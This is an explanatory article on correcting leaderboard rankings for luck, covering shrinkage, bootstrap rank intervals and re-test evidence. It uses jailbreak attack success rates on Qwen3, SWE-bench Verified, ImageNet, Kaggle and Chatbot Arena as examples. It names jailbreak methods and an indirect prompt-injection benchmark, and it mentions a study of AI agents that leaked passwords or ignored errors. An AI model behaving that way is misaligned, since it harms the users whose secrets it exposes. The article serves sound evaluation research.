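But three of the four early leaders were not exceptional. Robinson, Howard and Johnstone had started at .378, .356 and .333, and none of them hit .300 for the rest of the season. No one could have told from the early averages alone which of the four was exceptional. Efron and Morris knew about Clemente from his performance in other years. Similarly, a tester might have good reason to exempt an attack from shrinkage if it had already done well on other requests, but not if the score in question is the only evidence that it is unusual.

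A compromise is to limit how far any score can move. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, and Efron calculates that this gives up only about 10% of the overall benefit. Efron and Morris also tried a tighter limit, which raised the prediction to .351. In theory, this keeps 80% of the benefit and reduces the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.6 to 1.5 times that of a raw average.

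The limit also reduces the shrinkage of scores that are extreme only because of luck. Munson started at .178 and later hit .316, and the prediction for him was worse with either limit than without one. On Qwen3, neither limit would change anything, since shrinkage moves DeepInception's score by less than a third of its standard error. Shrinkage can seriously distort an exceptional attack's score only when the scores are too noisy to identify that attack reliably.

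### Which attacks belong in the same group

Shrinking the eight attacks' scores toward their average of 23% assumes that the average is informative about each attack. But the attacks are very different methods, and the average depends on which ones Nguyen and colleagues chose to include. Adding another three ineffective attacks would lower the average and pull DeepInception's estimate toward that lower number.

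Stein's theorem holds even when the quantities are unrelated. If their values are very far apart, S is large, so the formula hardly shrinks anything and the benefit almost disappears. The choice of group affects the result most when the scores are noisy. Removing the three least effective attacks raises the average on Qwen3 to 36% and lowers the reliability to 0.72, but these changes mostly offset each other, and DeepInception's estimate is still 46%.

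Testers can also shrink each attack's score toward the average of its family. Four of the eight attacks (PAIR, GCG, AutoDAN and rewriting) use an automated search and average 24.5%, while the other four average 22%. Using the two family averages changes DeepInception's estimate by only about 0.2 points, because this division explains almost none of the differences in ASR. Another division might explain more, but testers who try several after seeing the scores will tend to find one that raises the estimate for an attack they favor.

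In another example, Efron and Morris used shrinkage to estimate the error rates of a statistical test at 17 sample sizes. In theory, the rates should be closer to 5% for larger samples, so they had a reason before seeing the results to handle the nine smaller sizes and the eight larger ones separately. Most of the improvement came from shrinking the estimates as a single group, which cut the total error from 18.9 to 10.2. Using two groups reduced it to 9.9, and a bolder version of the two-group formula reduced it to 8.9.

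When a measured characteristic predicts the scores, each score can be shrunk toward a fitted line instead of an average. Efron's example is the kidney function of 157 volunteers, which declines with age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, but the line fitted to all the volunteers predicts −1.46 at that age. With an assumed noise variance of 1, shrinkage moves the score to about −0.45. For attacks, the characteristic could be the number of responses allowed per request, although a line fitted to eight attacks would be very uncertain.

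### Unequal tests can change the order

Equal shrinkage keeps the scores in the same order, so someone who only wants to know which attack to try first on Qwen3 would choose DeepInception with or without it. The shrunken scores matter for decisions that depend on the size of a lead, such as whether a new attack is worth the extra compute.

The order can change if some attacks have had more testing than others. Stanford's *Regression to the mean*, a set of course notes, writes the estimate as a weighted average:

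estimate = (average/τ² + score/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

A score from a small test has a large σ² and therefore little weight. Suppose a group of attacks averages 40%, and their true ASRs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Attack A succeeds on 60% of 20 requests, and attack B on 56% of 200. A's reliability is 0.45, so its estimate shrinks to 49%. B's reliability is 0.89, so its estimate shrinks only to 54%, which moves B ahead of A.

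Efron and Morris found such a reversal in real data. They estimated toxoplasmosis infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, relative to the rates expected from the ages of the people tested. The top city was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and the second was 21% above, with a standard error of 4. After shrinkage, the top city was 3.5% above and the second was 19% above. Small tests are more likely to produce extreme scores, so a leaderboard that mixes tests of different sizes will tend to have small ones at both the top and the bottom.

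### Models with several levels

The eight attacks' results on Llama 2 and Vicuna contain some information about their true ASRs on Qwen3. A hierarchical model can use all three sets of results at once. It might describe each attempt as

log odds of success = overall level + attack + target model + attack on that model + request

where the log odds are log(p / (1 − p)). Each kind of effect has its own spread, which the analyst estimates from the data. If attacks perform similarly on every target, the estimates for Qwen3 move strongly toward each attack's results elsewhere. If they don't, the estimates stay close to the Qwen3 scores. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

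The extra data would not settle which attack ranks first here. Under the same judge, DeepInception beat AutoDAN by 30% to 0% on Llama 2 but lost by 32% to 64% on Vicuna. PAP, which ranked third on Qwen3, succeeded on all 50 requests on Vicuna. The Qwen3 scores correlate at 0.66 with the Llama 2 scores and at 0.34 with the Vicuna scores, though both figures are very uncertain because there are only eight attacks.

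*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents a framework for fitting such models to AI evaluations. The framework handles responses nested within test items, items nested within subject areas, and different numbers of observations at each level. Luettgau and colleagues argue that treating every area separately exaggerates differences between models, and that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 observations per evaluation. Their rule of thumb is that conventional tests need 20 to 30 observations per group.

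They also point out that a fixed safety threshold is hard to apply to a single number. If a developer sets the threshold for concern at 25% of a test right, a score of 24.9% should hardly be more reassuring than 25.1%. A hierarchical model gives the probability that the true value is above the threshold, as the beta-binomial model did for DeepInception with a threshold of 50%.

The stability comes partly from the assumptions. The analyst must choose the model's structure and a prior distribution for each spread, then check that the fitting procedure worked. With three target models, there is little data on how much an attack's ASR varies between targets, so the prior can strongly affect how much the estimates move. The documentation for *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's software for analyzing logs from the testing program Inspect, recommends it only for users who have already explored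 their data and understand the candidate models.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a toolkit that instead uses conventional confidence intervals. Its developers accept that Bayesian methods are more principled for small samples and give probabilities closer to what people already think a confidence interval means. They leave a Bayesian version for future work, and wonder whether users would ignore the uncertainty even if the statistics were well calibrated.

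## SWE-bench Verified: correcting a leaderboard for luck

A tester who knows which items each competitor succeeded on can estimate the luck in a ranking directly by resampling the items, instead of shrinking the scores. Xu and colleagues did this for rankings of language models on 14 benchmarks that test ability and involve no attacks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems to fix. Each competitor is a system made up of a language model and the software that lets it edit code.

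On February 27, 2026, the leaderboard had 173 systems, and the two leaders had each solved 396 tasks, or 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.90 points of that score, and they place 13 systems in the leading group. Scores have since risen. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, now archived, listed the top three at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2% on September 1, 2026, with first and second place only three tasks apart.

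### A correction for each position

The winner's curse concerns first place, but sorting noisy scores affects every position. Xu and colleagues call the general effect rank-induced bias. At position k it is

bias(k) = expected value of (score at position k − true score of the system that lands there)

At k = 1, this is the winner's curse. The bias belongs to the position, so whichever system comes first gets the first-place correction.

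Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because the true scores are unknown. With unlimited money, one could write thousands of new 500-task benchmarks and see how far the winners' scores exceeded their true values. The bootstrap approximates this without new tasks by drawing at random from the existing ones with replacement, so the same task can come up more than once.

Xu and colleagues drew 268 of the 500 tasks and ranked all 173 systems on that sample. They took the system that came first and subtracted its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the sample. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the differences. Scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500, so they then scaled the average down. With N tasks in the benchmark and m in each sample,

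correction(k) = √(m/N) × average of (score in the sample − score on all N tasks)

where each sample contributes the system that ranked kth in it. The scaling factor here is √(268/500) = 0.73, and the correction for first place is 1.12 points, so the winners of the samples must have exceeded their full scores by about 1.5 points on average. Because the two leaders are tied, Xu and colleagues give each of them the average of the corrections for first and second place, which is 0.90.

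Each draw keeps all the systems' results on a task together. If most systems fail the same hard tasks, the samples reproduce that pattern, so there is no need to estimate the correlations between systems separately.

### Why 268 tasks and not 500

The ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time. It works well for the average of one system's results but fails for rankings when systems are tied or nearly tied.

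Suppose systems A and B are equally good, and A happened to score higher. In new tests, each would win half the time. But the bootstrap starts from A's lead as if it were real and adds noise about as large as the noise that created the lead, so A wins 75% of the samples on average. Drawing fewer tasks adds more noise, so the accidental lead matters less. With 268 tasks out of 500, A wins about 70% of the samples, and its share approaches 50% as the samples get smaller.

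The correction has the same problem. If all the systems are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the share of the winner's inflation that the correction removes, on average, is

1 / √(1 + m/N)

This is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap and 81% for 268 tasks out of 500, however many systems there are.

Xu and colleagues prove that the leftover bias becomes negligible compared with the original bias as the benchmark grows, provided that m also grows but m/N shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes groups of exactly tied systems with clear gaps between the groups. With their choice of m = N^0.9, m/N falls to one-tenth only when the benchmark has ten billion tasks, so the proof offers little reassurance about a benchmark of ordinary size. The evidence for using the method on 500 tasks therefore comes from simulations and held-out tests.

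Xu and colleagues show a drawback of much smaller samples by simulating two systems on 500 tasks. When the true success rates are 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse system wins 43.4% of the time, and the winner's score averages 51.5% although its true rate averages only 50.3%. If the true rates are instead 50% and 60%, the better system nearly always wins and its score needs almost no correction.

| True success rates | Tasks per sample | Winner's average inflation | Average correction |
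|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% and 50.5% | 268 | 1.23 points | 1.01 points |
| 50.0% and 50.5% | 41 | 1.26 points | 1.21 points |
| 50% and 60% | 268 | 0.01 points | 0.18 points |
| 50% and 60% | 41 | 0.01 points | 0.82 points |

The correction based on smaller samples is almost exactly right for the near tie, but it subtracts 0.82 points from a winner that had not been lucky. In samples of 41 tasks, chance can erase a real 10-point gap, and the better system comes first only 81% of the time, compared with 97% in samples of 268.

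No value of m suits both cases. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) proved that small samples give the correct distribution of ranks when true gaps are either much smaller than the noise in the full test or much larger than the noise in a sample. The proof doesn't cover the gaps in between, which are common on leaderboards.

In further simulations with 500 or 2,000 tasks, Xu and colleagues found that their usual choice of sample size had a typical error within 8% of the best choice's, except when all the systems were tied. It was also the most cautious of the six choices they tried on the real leaderboards. For SWE-bench Verified, the first-place correction rises from 1.12 points with samples of 268 tasks to 1.91 points with samples of 12.

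### Thirteen systems in the top tier

The same samples show how secure each position is. Xu and colleagues record how often each system takes each position and collect the results in a rank probability matrix, with a row for each system and a column for each position. If two systems tie in a sample, they share the positions equally. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders come first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the system in third place, which solved two fewer tasks, comes first in 26.4%.

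A rank interval summarizes one row of the matrix. By default, it leaves out 10% of the samples at each end. The interval runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders, from 1 to 7 for third place, and from 5 to 21 for the two systems tied for ninth.

Xu and colleagues then group systems into tiers. They start at the top and keep adding the next system as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one position. The first 13 systems could all plausibly be sixth, so they form the top tier. Without this rule, a chain of overlaps could put clearly different systems in the same tier, because A's interval may overlap B's, and B's may overlap C's, even when A's and C's don't overlap.

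Systems in the same tier may not be equally good, and the size of a tier depends on how wide the intervals are. The top tier has 24 systems with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The intervals are also not guaranteed to contain the true rank at the stated rate.

In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.90 points that Xu and colleagues subtract from the current leaders' scores to correct for luck. They advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

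This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that the seven records were luck. The 0.90 points apply to the leaders of February 2026, and earlier record holders probably had fewer rivals. The previous record holder had usually been lucky too, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the inflation. Correction narrows the gap between first and fifth place only slightly, from 2.40 to 2.13 points, but it narrows the gap between first and third from 0.40 points to 0.10.

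### Does the correction work?

The corrections to the top score on the 14 benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven are larger than 1 point. Twelve of the benchmarks have more than one system in the top tier. Six have between 50 and 140 tasks, which is about the number of requests in most attack tests. Three of these six use customer-service scenarios from Tau2-Bench, and the other three use questions from LiveBench.

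| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Correction | Systems in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 points | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 2.20 points | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 points | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7% | 1.11 points | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8% | 1.90 points | 4 |

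Retail and Telecom have the same number of tasks and systems, but very different corrections. Telecom's leader came first in 94% of the samples, so luck had little effect on its rank.

To test the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the systems and calculated the corrections on one half, then scored the same systems on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. Before correction, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points. After correction, the average error was 0.73 points, ignoring its direction. (A half-size benchmark has about 1.4 times the inflation of the full one, so both figures overstate the errors on the full benchmarks.)

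The correction worked less well on some benchmarks than on average. On LiveBench instruction following, where each half had only 25 tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before correction and 3.2 points too high after. On Tau2 Airline, the correction turned a 4.4-point error into a 1.6-point error in the opposite direction. It increased the error from 0.2 to 0.4 points on Telecom and from 0.2 to 0.6 points on a pooled version of LiveBench. Both had a clear leader, so they are examples in real data of the overshoot in the two-system simulation.

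Xu and colleagues also simulated leaderboards like SWE-bench Verified with known true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.21. The ordinary bootstrap left an error of 0.46 points. Beta-binomial shrinkage, the method applied earlier to the eight attacks on Qwen3, left 1.10. This is probably because the 173 scores are so spread out that they look very reliable as a group, even though the leaders are close together.

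A winner's corrected score can still be well off. In the simulation, the correction reduced the typical error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. It removes an average winner's luck, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether a particular winner had more or less luck than that.

### Applying it to attacks

The calculation also works for red teaming attacks tested on the same set of requests. It needs only a table showing whether each attack succeeded on each request, but papers seldom publish one. Attacks tested on different requests in different papers can't be resampled together.

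With 50 to 200 requests, the correction would be larger but less complete than on SWE-bench Verified. When the ten equally good attacks in the earlier example shared 100 requests, the winner's score was 5.4 points too high on average. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a tester would draw 63 requests at a time, and the correction would remove about 4.3 points, leaving 1.1. With 50 requests, it would remove about 6.0 of the 7.7 points. Correcting the score this way is much better than not correcting it, but the simulations behind the choice of m used at least 500 tasks, and the held-out results for the 50-task benchmarks were mixed.

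Before choosing m, a tester can check how spread out the attacks' scores are by dividing their range by the standard error of an average score. For the eight attacks on Qwen3, this gives about 8. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the true scores spanned 0, 2 or 15 standard errors, and their usual m did well at 2 and 15. Ten nearly equal attacks would need a smaller m.

Scores of zero cause a different problem, because the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about them. If a defense blocked the attack on all 50 requests, its ASR will also be zero in every sample drawn from them, but 50 requests are too few to rule out a true rate of several percent. The correction is therefore likely to be too small for rankings of defenses, where the winners have scores near zero.

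Resampling also assumes that the requests are independent. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project may be hard or easy together, so Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis treating each project as a block. The first-place correction hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 systems to four. On Telecom, which has only three kinds of problem, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Harmful requests also come in groups, since an attack may do well on one kind of harm and badly on another.

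*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole groups. It tests defenses against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Each of its 90 cases has several versions of an attack, which stay together in every draw. It uses the same draws for all the defenses, so it can put an interval around each defense's improvement over no defense.

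### Luck and bias that resampling misses

Xu and colleagues treat the saved responses and the judges' labels as fixed, and say that variation from new responses or new judgments must be assessed separately. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares attacks given the same number of calls to the target model, says the same about its own intervals. It resampled requests 2,000 times for two target models and found that the intervals of some attacks overlapped at particular numbers of calls.

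The warning is too broad when each request gets only one response. The luck in the responses then varies from request to request, so resampling the requests captures it too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) offers some support from a programming benchmark with 16 models. It could separate only three of the 15 pairs of neighboring models when it resampled both the problems and the repeated runs on each problem, and three or four when it resampled only the problems.

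Luck can also affect a whole run. Some attacks search once for a prompt and then use it on every request. If that search goes unusually well, all the results are better than they would normally be. Sampling requests can't reveal this, so the attack has to be run again with a new seed.

Resampling also doesn't remove a judge's consistent mistakes. If the keyword-matching verdicts of Nguyen and colleagues were resampled, the low-resource-language attacks would stay near the top, and a narrow rank interval would make a wrong ranking look reliable.

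The correction doesn't account for differences in protocol either. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI upgraded the software around the models, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use in February 2026, and models' scores improved significantly.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

Another way to get a rank interval is to compare the competitors two at a time. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, test whether each model is significantly better or worse than each of the others, with a correction for the number of tests. They then get each model's interval by counting how many models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. For example, if among eight attacks two are significantly better than a given attack and three are significantly worse, its true rank should be between third and fifth.

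In their simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. The pairwise intervals contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. Pairwise intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but they are safer than the ordinary bootstrap for attacks that may be nearly equal. Xu and colleagues' use of smaller samples should reduce the problem with ties, but they don't report how often their intervals contain the true rank.

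Even a valid interval can mislead a reader who looks up only the winner. A 95% interval usually contains the true value for a model named in advance, but Neuhof and Benjamini warn that this is not enough for a model selected because of its rank. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore offers two versions, one for a single model and a simultaneous one for all the models. A claim about whichever attack came first needs the simultaneous version.

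The result also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they averaged the same scores within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the intervals widened, and three models could plausibly have been fourth. The narrow intervals apply to that set of questions, while the wider ones allow for new subjects.

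Someone testing attacks can similarly choose to treat individual requests, kinds of harm or target models as the sample. If they want to know which attack will work best on new kinds of harm, they should treat the kinds of harm as the sample, even if that leaves only ten observations.

Neuhof and Benjamini also suggest setting a margin, such as 2 percentage points, below which a difference is too small to matter. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, and the margin keeps it from determining the ranking.

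### A leader that stood clear

Some leaderboards do have a clear winner. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models at points where an AI agent had done something undesirable, such as leaking a password or ignoring an error. They built 107 small benchmarks, each for one kind of behavior, and measured how often each model responded appropriately. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 33.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was second with 29.3%.

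Min and colleagues resampled the 107 benchmarks 5,000 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the samples. Its lead of 4.2 points had a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.6. The other eight models formed two groups, with rank intervals between second and fifth in one and between sixth and ninth in the other. Within each group, no two models adjacent in rank differed significantly.

The order of the two leading scores is more certain than their overlapping intervals, 28.7% to 38.2% and 24.8% to 34.0%, might suggest. Benchmark problems that were hard for one model were usually hard for the other, so the lead's standard error is only about 1.25 points, and the lead is about 3.4 standard errors. If the two scores had been independent, the standard error would have been 3.4 points and the lead only 1.2 standard errors.

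Min and colleagues used the ordinary bootstrap, which handles ties poorly, but that hardly matters for a lead this large. Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the three judges, which could have introduced a bias that resampling can't detect. It still came first when they removed the scores it gave.

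## ImageNet, Kaggle and image-classifier defenses: what happened on re-test

Researchers can use resampling to predict the result of a second test, but they seldom run one. Image classification is an exception. For almost a decade, researchers had scored new models on the same few collections of images, and had often adjusted a model's settings until its test score rose. If the leaders' scores came from luck and repeated tuning, they should have fallen on new images.

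### New images for old models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In ImageNet, a model has to name the object in a photograph, and CIFAR-10 is a similar task with much smaller pictures. The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check that each one showed the right object. They then ran existing models on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

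All the models did worse on re-test, but their order hardly changed. On ImageNet, 64 neural networks each lost 10 to 14 percentage points, and the leader's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Losses on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3 to 15 points. The full ImageNet results cover 67 models, including three of an older type. Of these, 32 kept the same rank and none moved more than five places. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.997.

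Recht and colleagues split the drop in a model's score into three parts:

original score − new score = (original score − true accuracy on the old kind of image) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score)

The drop in a classifier's accuracy on a new test set has three parts. The first is the amount by which the original score overstates accuracy on similar images, which lucky selection and tuning on the test set increase. The second is the extra difficulty of the new images, and the third is sampling error in the new test, which is rarely more than one percentage point with 10,000 images.

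If the first part had been large, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had been tuning against the same images for longer. But the better models, which were mostly newer, lost less. On ImageNet, the line that best predicts the new score is

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

so a lead of one point on the old images was worth 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it was worth 1.69 points. When Fang and colleagues re-tested published jailbreaks, the slope was only 0.74.

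Harder images are the more likely explanation for the drop. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. In one, an average of 73% of the workers had agreed that an image showed the named object, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. With 85% agreement, it was 3.2 points lower, and with 93% it was 2.1 points higher. Choosing different correctly labeled images therefore changed the average score by 14 points, although the original scores predicted the new ones well in all three versions.

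A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network with skill s correctly labels an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising μ makes the test harder for every network, but more skilled networks still score higher. The ImageNet results fit this pattern fairly well. When scores are converted back through the normal curve, the leader fell by 0.36 units and AlexNet, an early network in 64th place, fell by 0.31. AlexNet lost more in percentage points, 12.5 against 10.7, because the curve is steeper near 50%, which is also why the slope can be greater than 1.

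Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but that would also have left the ranking intact.

### Ten thousand images against one hundred

The order held mainly because the test set was large enough to keep sampling error small compared with the differences between models. A score on 10,000 images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point. The 61 best networks scored between 55.8% and 72.2% on the new images, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. At an accuracy of 65%, the error variance is 0.23 squared points and the total variance is 18.9, so the reliability is 1 − 0.23/18.9, or 0.99. The networks were also tested on the same images, which makes their order even more reliable.

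A smaller test of the same networks would have given a much less stable ranking. If each network had been tested on its own 100 images, the standard error would have been 4.8 points and the reliability 0.45. With 50 images each, the reliability would have been 0.29. The differences in true accuracy would have been the same, but most of the spread in scores would have been noise.

Even 10,000 images were not enough to determine which model was best. The original top four were within 0.4 points of each other, and on the new images all four scored 72.1% or 72.2%. All four changed rank, and the original leader came third.

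### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The website Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions with a built-in re-test. Organizers randomly divide the test examples into a public and a private part. Contestants see only their public scores while the competition runs, and can submit repeatedly to improve them. The private scores, revealed at the end, decide the winner.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In 29 of these, the average public score was within about 2 points of the average private score and did not tend to be higher. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still matched closely. Its public and private test sets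 each had about 249,000 examples, so the standard error of a score was no more than 0.1 points.

The best submissions could have benefited most from luck, so Roelofs and colleagues checked the top 10% separately. In the four most popular accuracy competitions, this group's public scores were at most about a point too high. The researchers also calculated how often a random division of the test would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Many gaps were larger than chance would explain, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting (fitting the quirks of the test examples instead of the task) probably occurred, but it was too small to matter much.

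Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and Roelofs and colleagues treated them as outliers. One had not divided its examples at random. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. Two had private tests of 100 and 209 examples, and the last had a public test of 90. A public test that small can easily turn out less difficult than the private one by chance, which raises all the public scores.

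Excluding those competitions makes sense for a study of repeated submissions. But their tests are about the same size as most jailbreak tests, so the reassuring results from the other 29 competitions may not apply to jailbreak tests. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, although they say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

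They also left out changes in rank, because many contestants have nearly identical scores and a tiny change can move them a long way. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes one case, a competition with close to 2,000 participants to detect the Higgs boson in particle-physics data. The public leader, who had adjusted parameters semi-automatically to raise the public score, finished eighth. Resampling showed that the winner's position was secure, but second and third place could have been reversed.

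*MS MARCO* (2021) compares two rankings on a search-engine benchmark, a public one based on 5,793 queries and a private one based on 45. With the same kind of relevance labels, the public leader's expected rank on the private queries was third or fourth, depending on the scoring rule. Its range of possible ranks was also wider there, as expected with so few queries.

### When everyone tunes on the test

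Thousands of submissions to one test could produce a severe winner's curse, depending on the test's size. Suppose 1,000 submissions all have a true accuracy of 50%, with independent, normally distributed errors in their scores. The best score would be, on average, 3.24 standard errors too high, which is about 1.6 percentage points on a test with 10,000 examples and 16 points on a test with 100.

Submissions are seldom independent, though. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the lack of overfitting partly to the similarity of competing models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of the error variance is specific to each model, so the excess shrinks to √0.1 of its size, or 0.5 points with 10,000 examples and 5 points with 100. Trying a thousand slightly different versions of an attack on 100 requests could therefore still inflate the best score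 considerably.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much tuning on the test set adds to test scores. They trained 36,000 models, using eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. They repeated the experiment 30 times for each design, with newly drawn data each time. In each repetition, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and picked the best one twice, once by its score on separate validation data and once by its test score.

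Choosing settings on the test data raised the average score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. In nearly half of those runs, the same settings won on both sets of data, so there was nothing to gain. On MRPC, a much smaller language benchmark, the increase was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The best of the eight designs was the same under both rules on all five benchmarks. The rest of the order also matched on three of them, and one adjacent pair swapped places on each of the other two.

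These results agree with *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which found no overtuning in about 60% of the hyperparameter searches it examined. But Fregonara and colleagues used random search and caution that methods that learn from earlier scores could overfit more.

The rankings stayed the same because every competitor had the same advantage of tuning on the test data. On MRPC, the second-placed design scored 85.96% when tuned on validation data and 87.13% when tuned on test data. The leader scored 86.23% when tuned on validation data, so the second-placed design would have passed the leader if only the second-placed design had been tuned on test data. A red team gets the same unfair advantage if it tunes only its own attack.

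### Defenses that looked strong because of weak tests

Image-classifier defenses did much worse on re-test. These defenses are meant to stop an attacker from making a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. Researchers measure them by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested published defenses with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. They used the same settings for every deterministic defense and counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks worked. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in 48 of 49 cases, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and more than 30 points in eight. The one exception had originally faced a test that used much more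 computation than AutoAttack. They also tested nine randomized defenses, with small adjustments to the battery. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The largest group in their results consists of 25 defenses tested on CIFAR-10 with the same limit on how far an attacker may change an image. These are the five with the highest reported scores:

| Reported rank | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack result | New rank |
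|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.9% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 21 |

The defense with the best published score ranked 17th of the 25 on re-test. The correlation between the published and new rankings was only 0.38. Several defenses presented as the best to date were weaker than one published in 2018.

The scores dropped because the re-tests used stronger attacks. Chance can't explain drops of this size. Even if every team had used only 1,000 images, the reliability of the 25 reported scores would have been about 0.98, so repeating the original tests on new images would probably have given nearly the same ranking.

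Weak tests also can only overstate robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack can miss a change that causes a misclassification, but it cannot find one where none exists. Every measured score, including AutoAttack's, is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and averaging more tests of the same kind would not bring the estimate closer to it.

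Choosing the highest score selects for this error just as it selects for luck. The five defenses in the table fell by an average of 25.7 points, while the other 20 fell by an average of 7.9. A defense could reach the top of the original ranking because it was strong or because it had faced an attack that worked badly against it, and a badly working attack seems to explain the ranking of four of the five.

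Croce and Hein could test only the defenses they could obtain or retrain. Several teams did not reply or could not supply a model, and their defenses might have done better or worse than the rest. Still, 57 of 58 scores fell, so the missing defenses are unlikely to change the finding that scores usually fell on re-test. Stronger testing has also lowered the reported robustness of defenses for language models.

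### Publishing the best of many variants

Selection can also happen before a score reaches the leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous responses to the same prompt, then converting the votes into scores. If ties are ignored, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead to about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

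To measure the effect of this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Part of that 38-point gap may have been a real difference in quality.

The intervals around the identical copies' scores extend about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between two identical models. The best of 27 identical variants would score about 2.0 standard errors too high on average, or 22 points, which is enough to pass several rivals. Real differences between the variants would raise the winner's score further, but that part of the gain would remain on a re-test.

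Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced larger gains, which they give as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew scores from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance and had nothing to do with real Arena data. A separate critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of 50 identical variants in which the scores barely differed.

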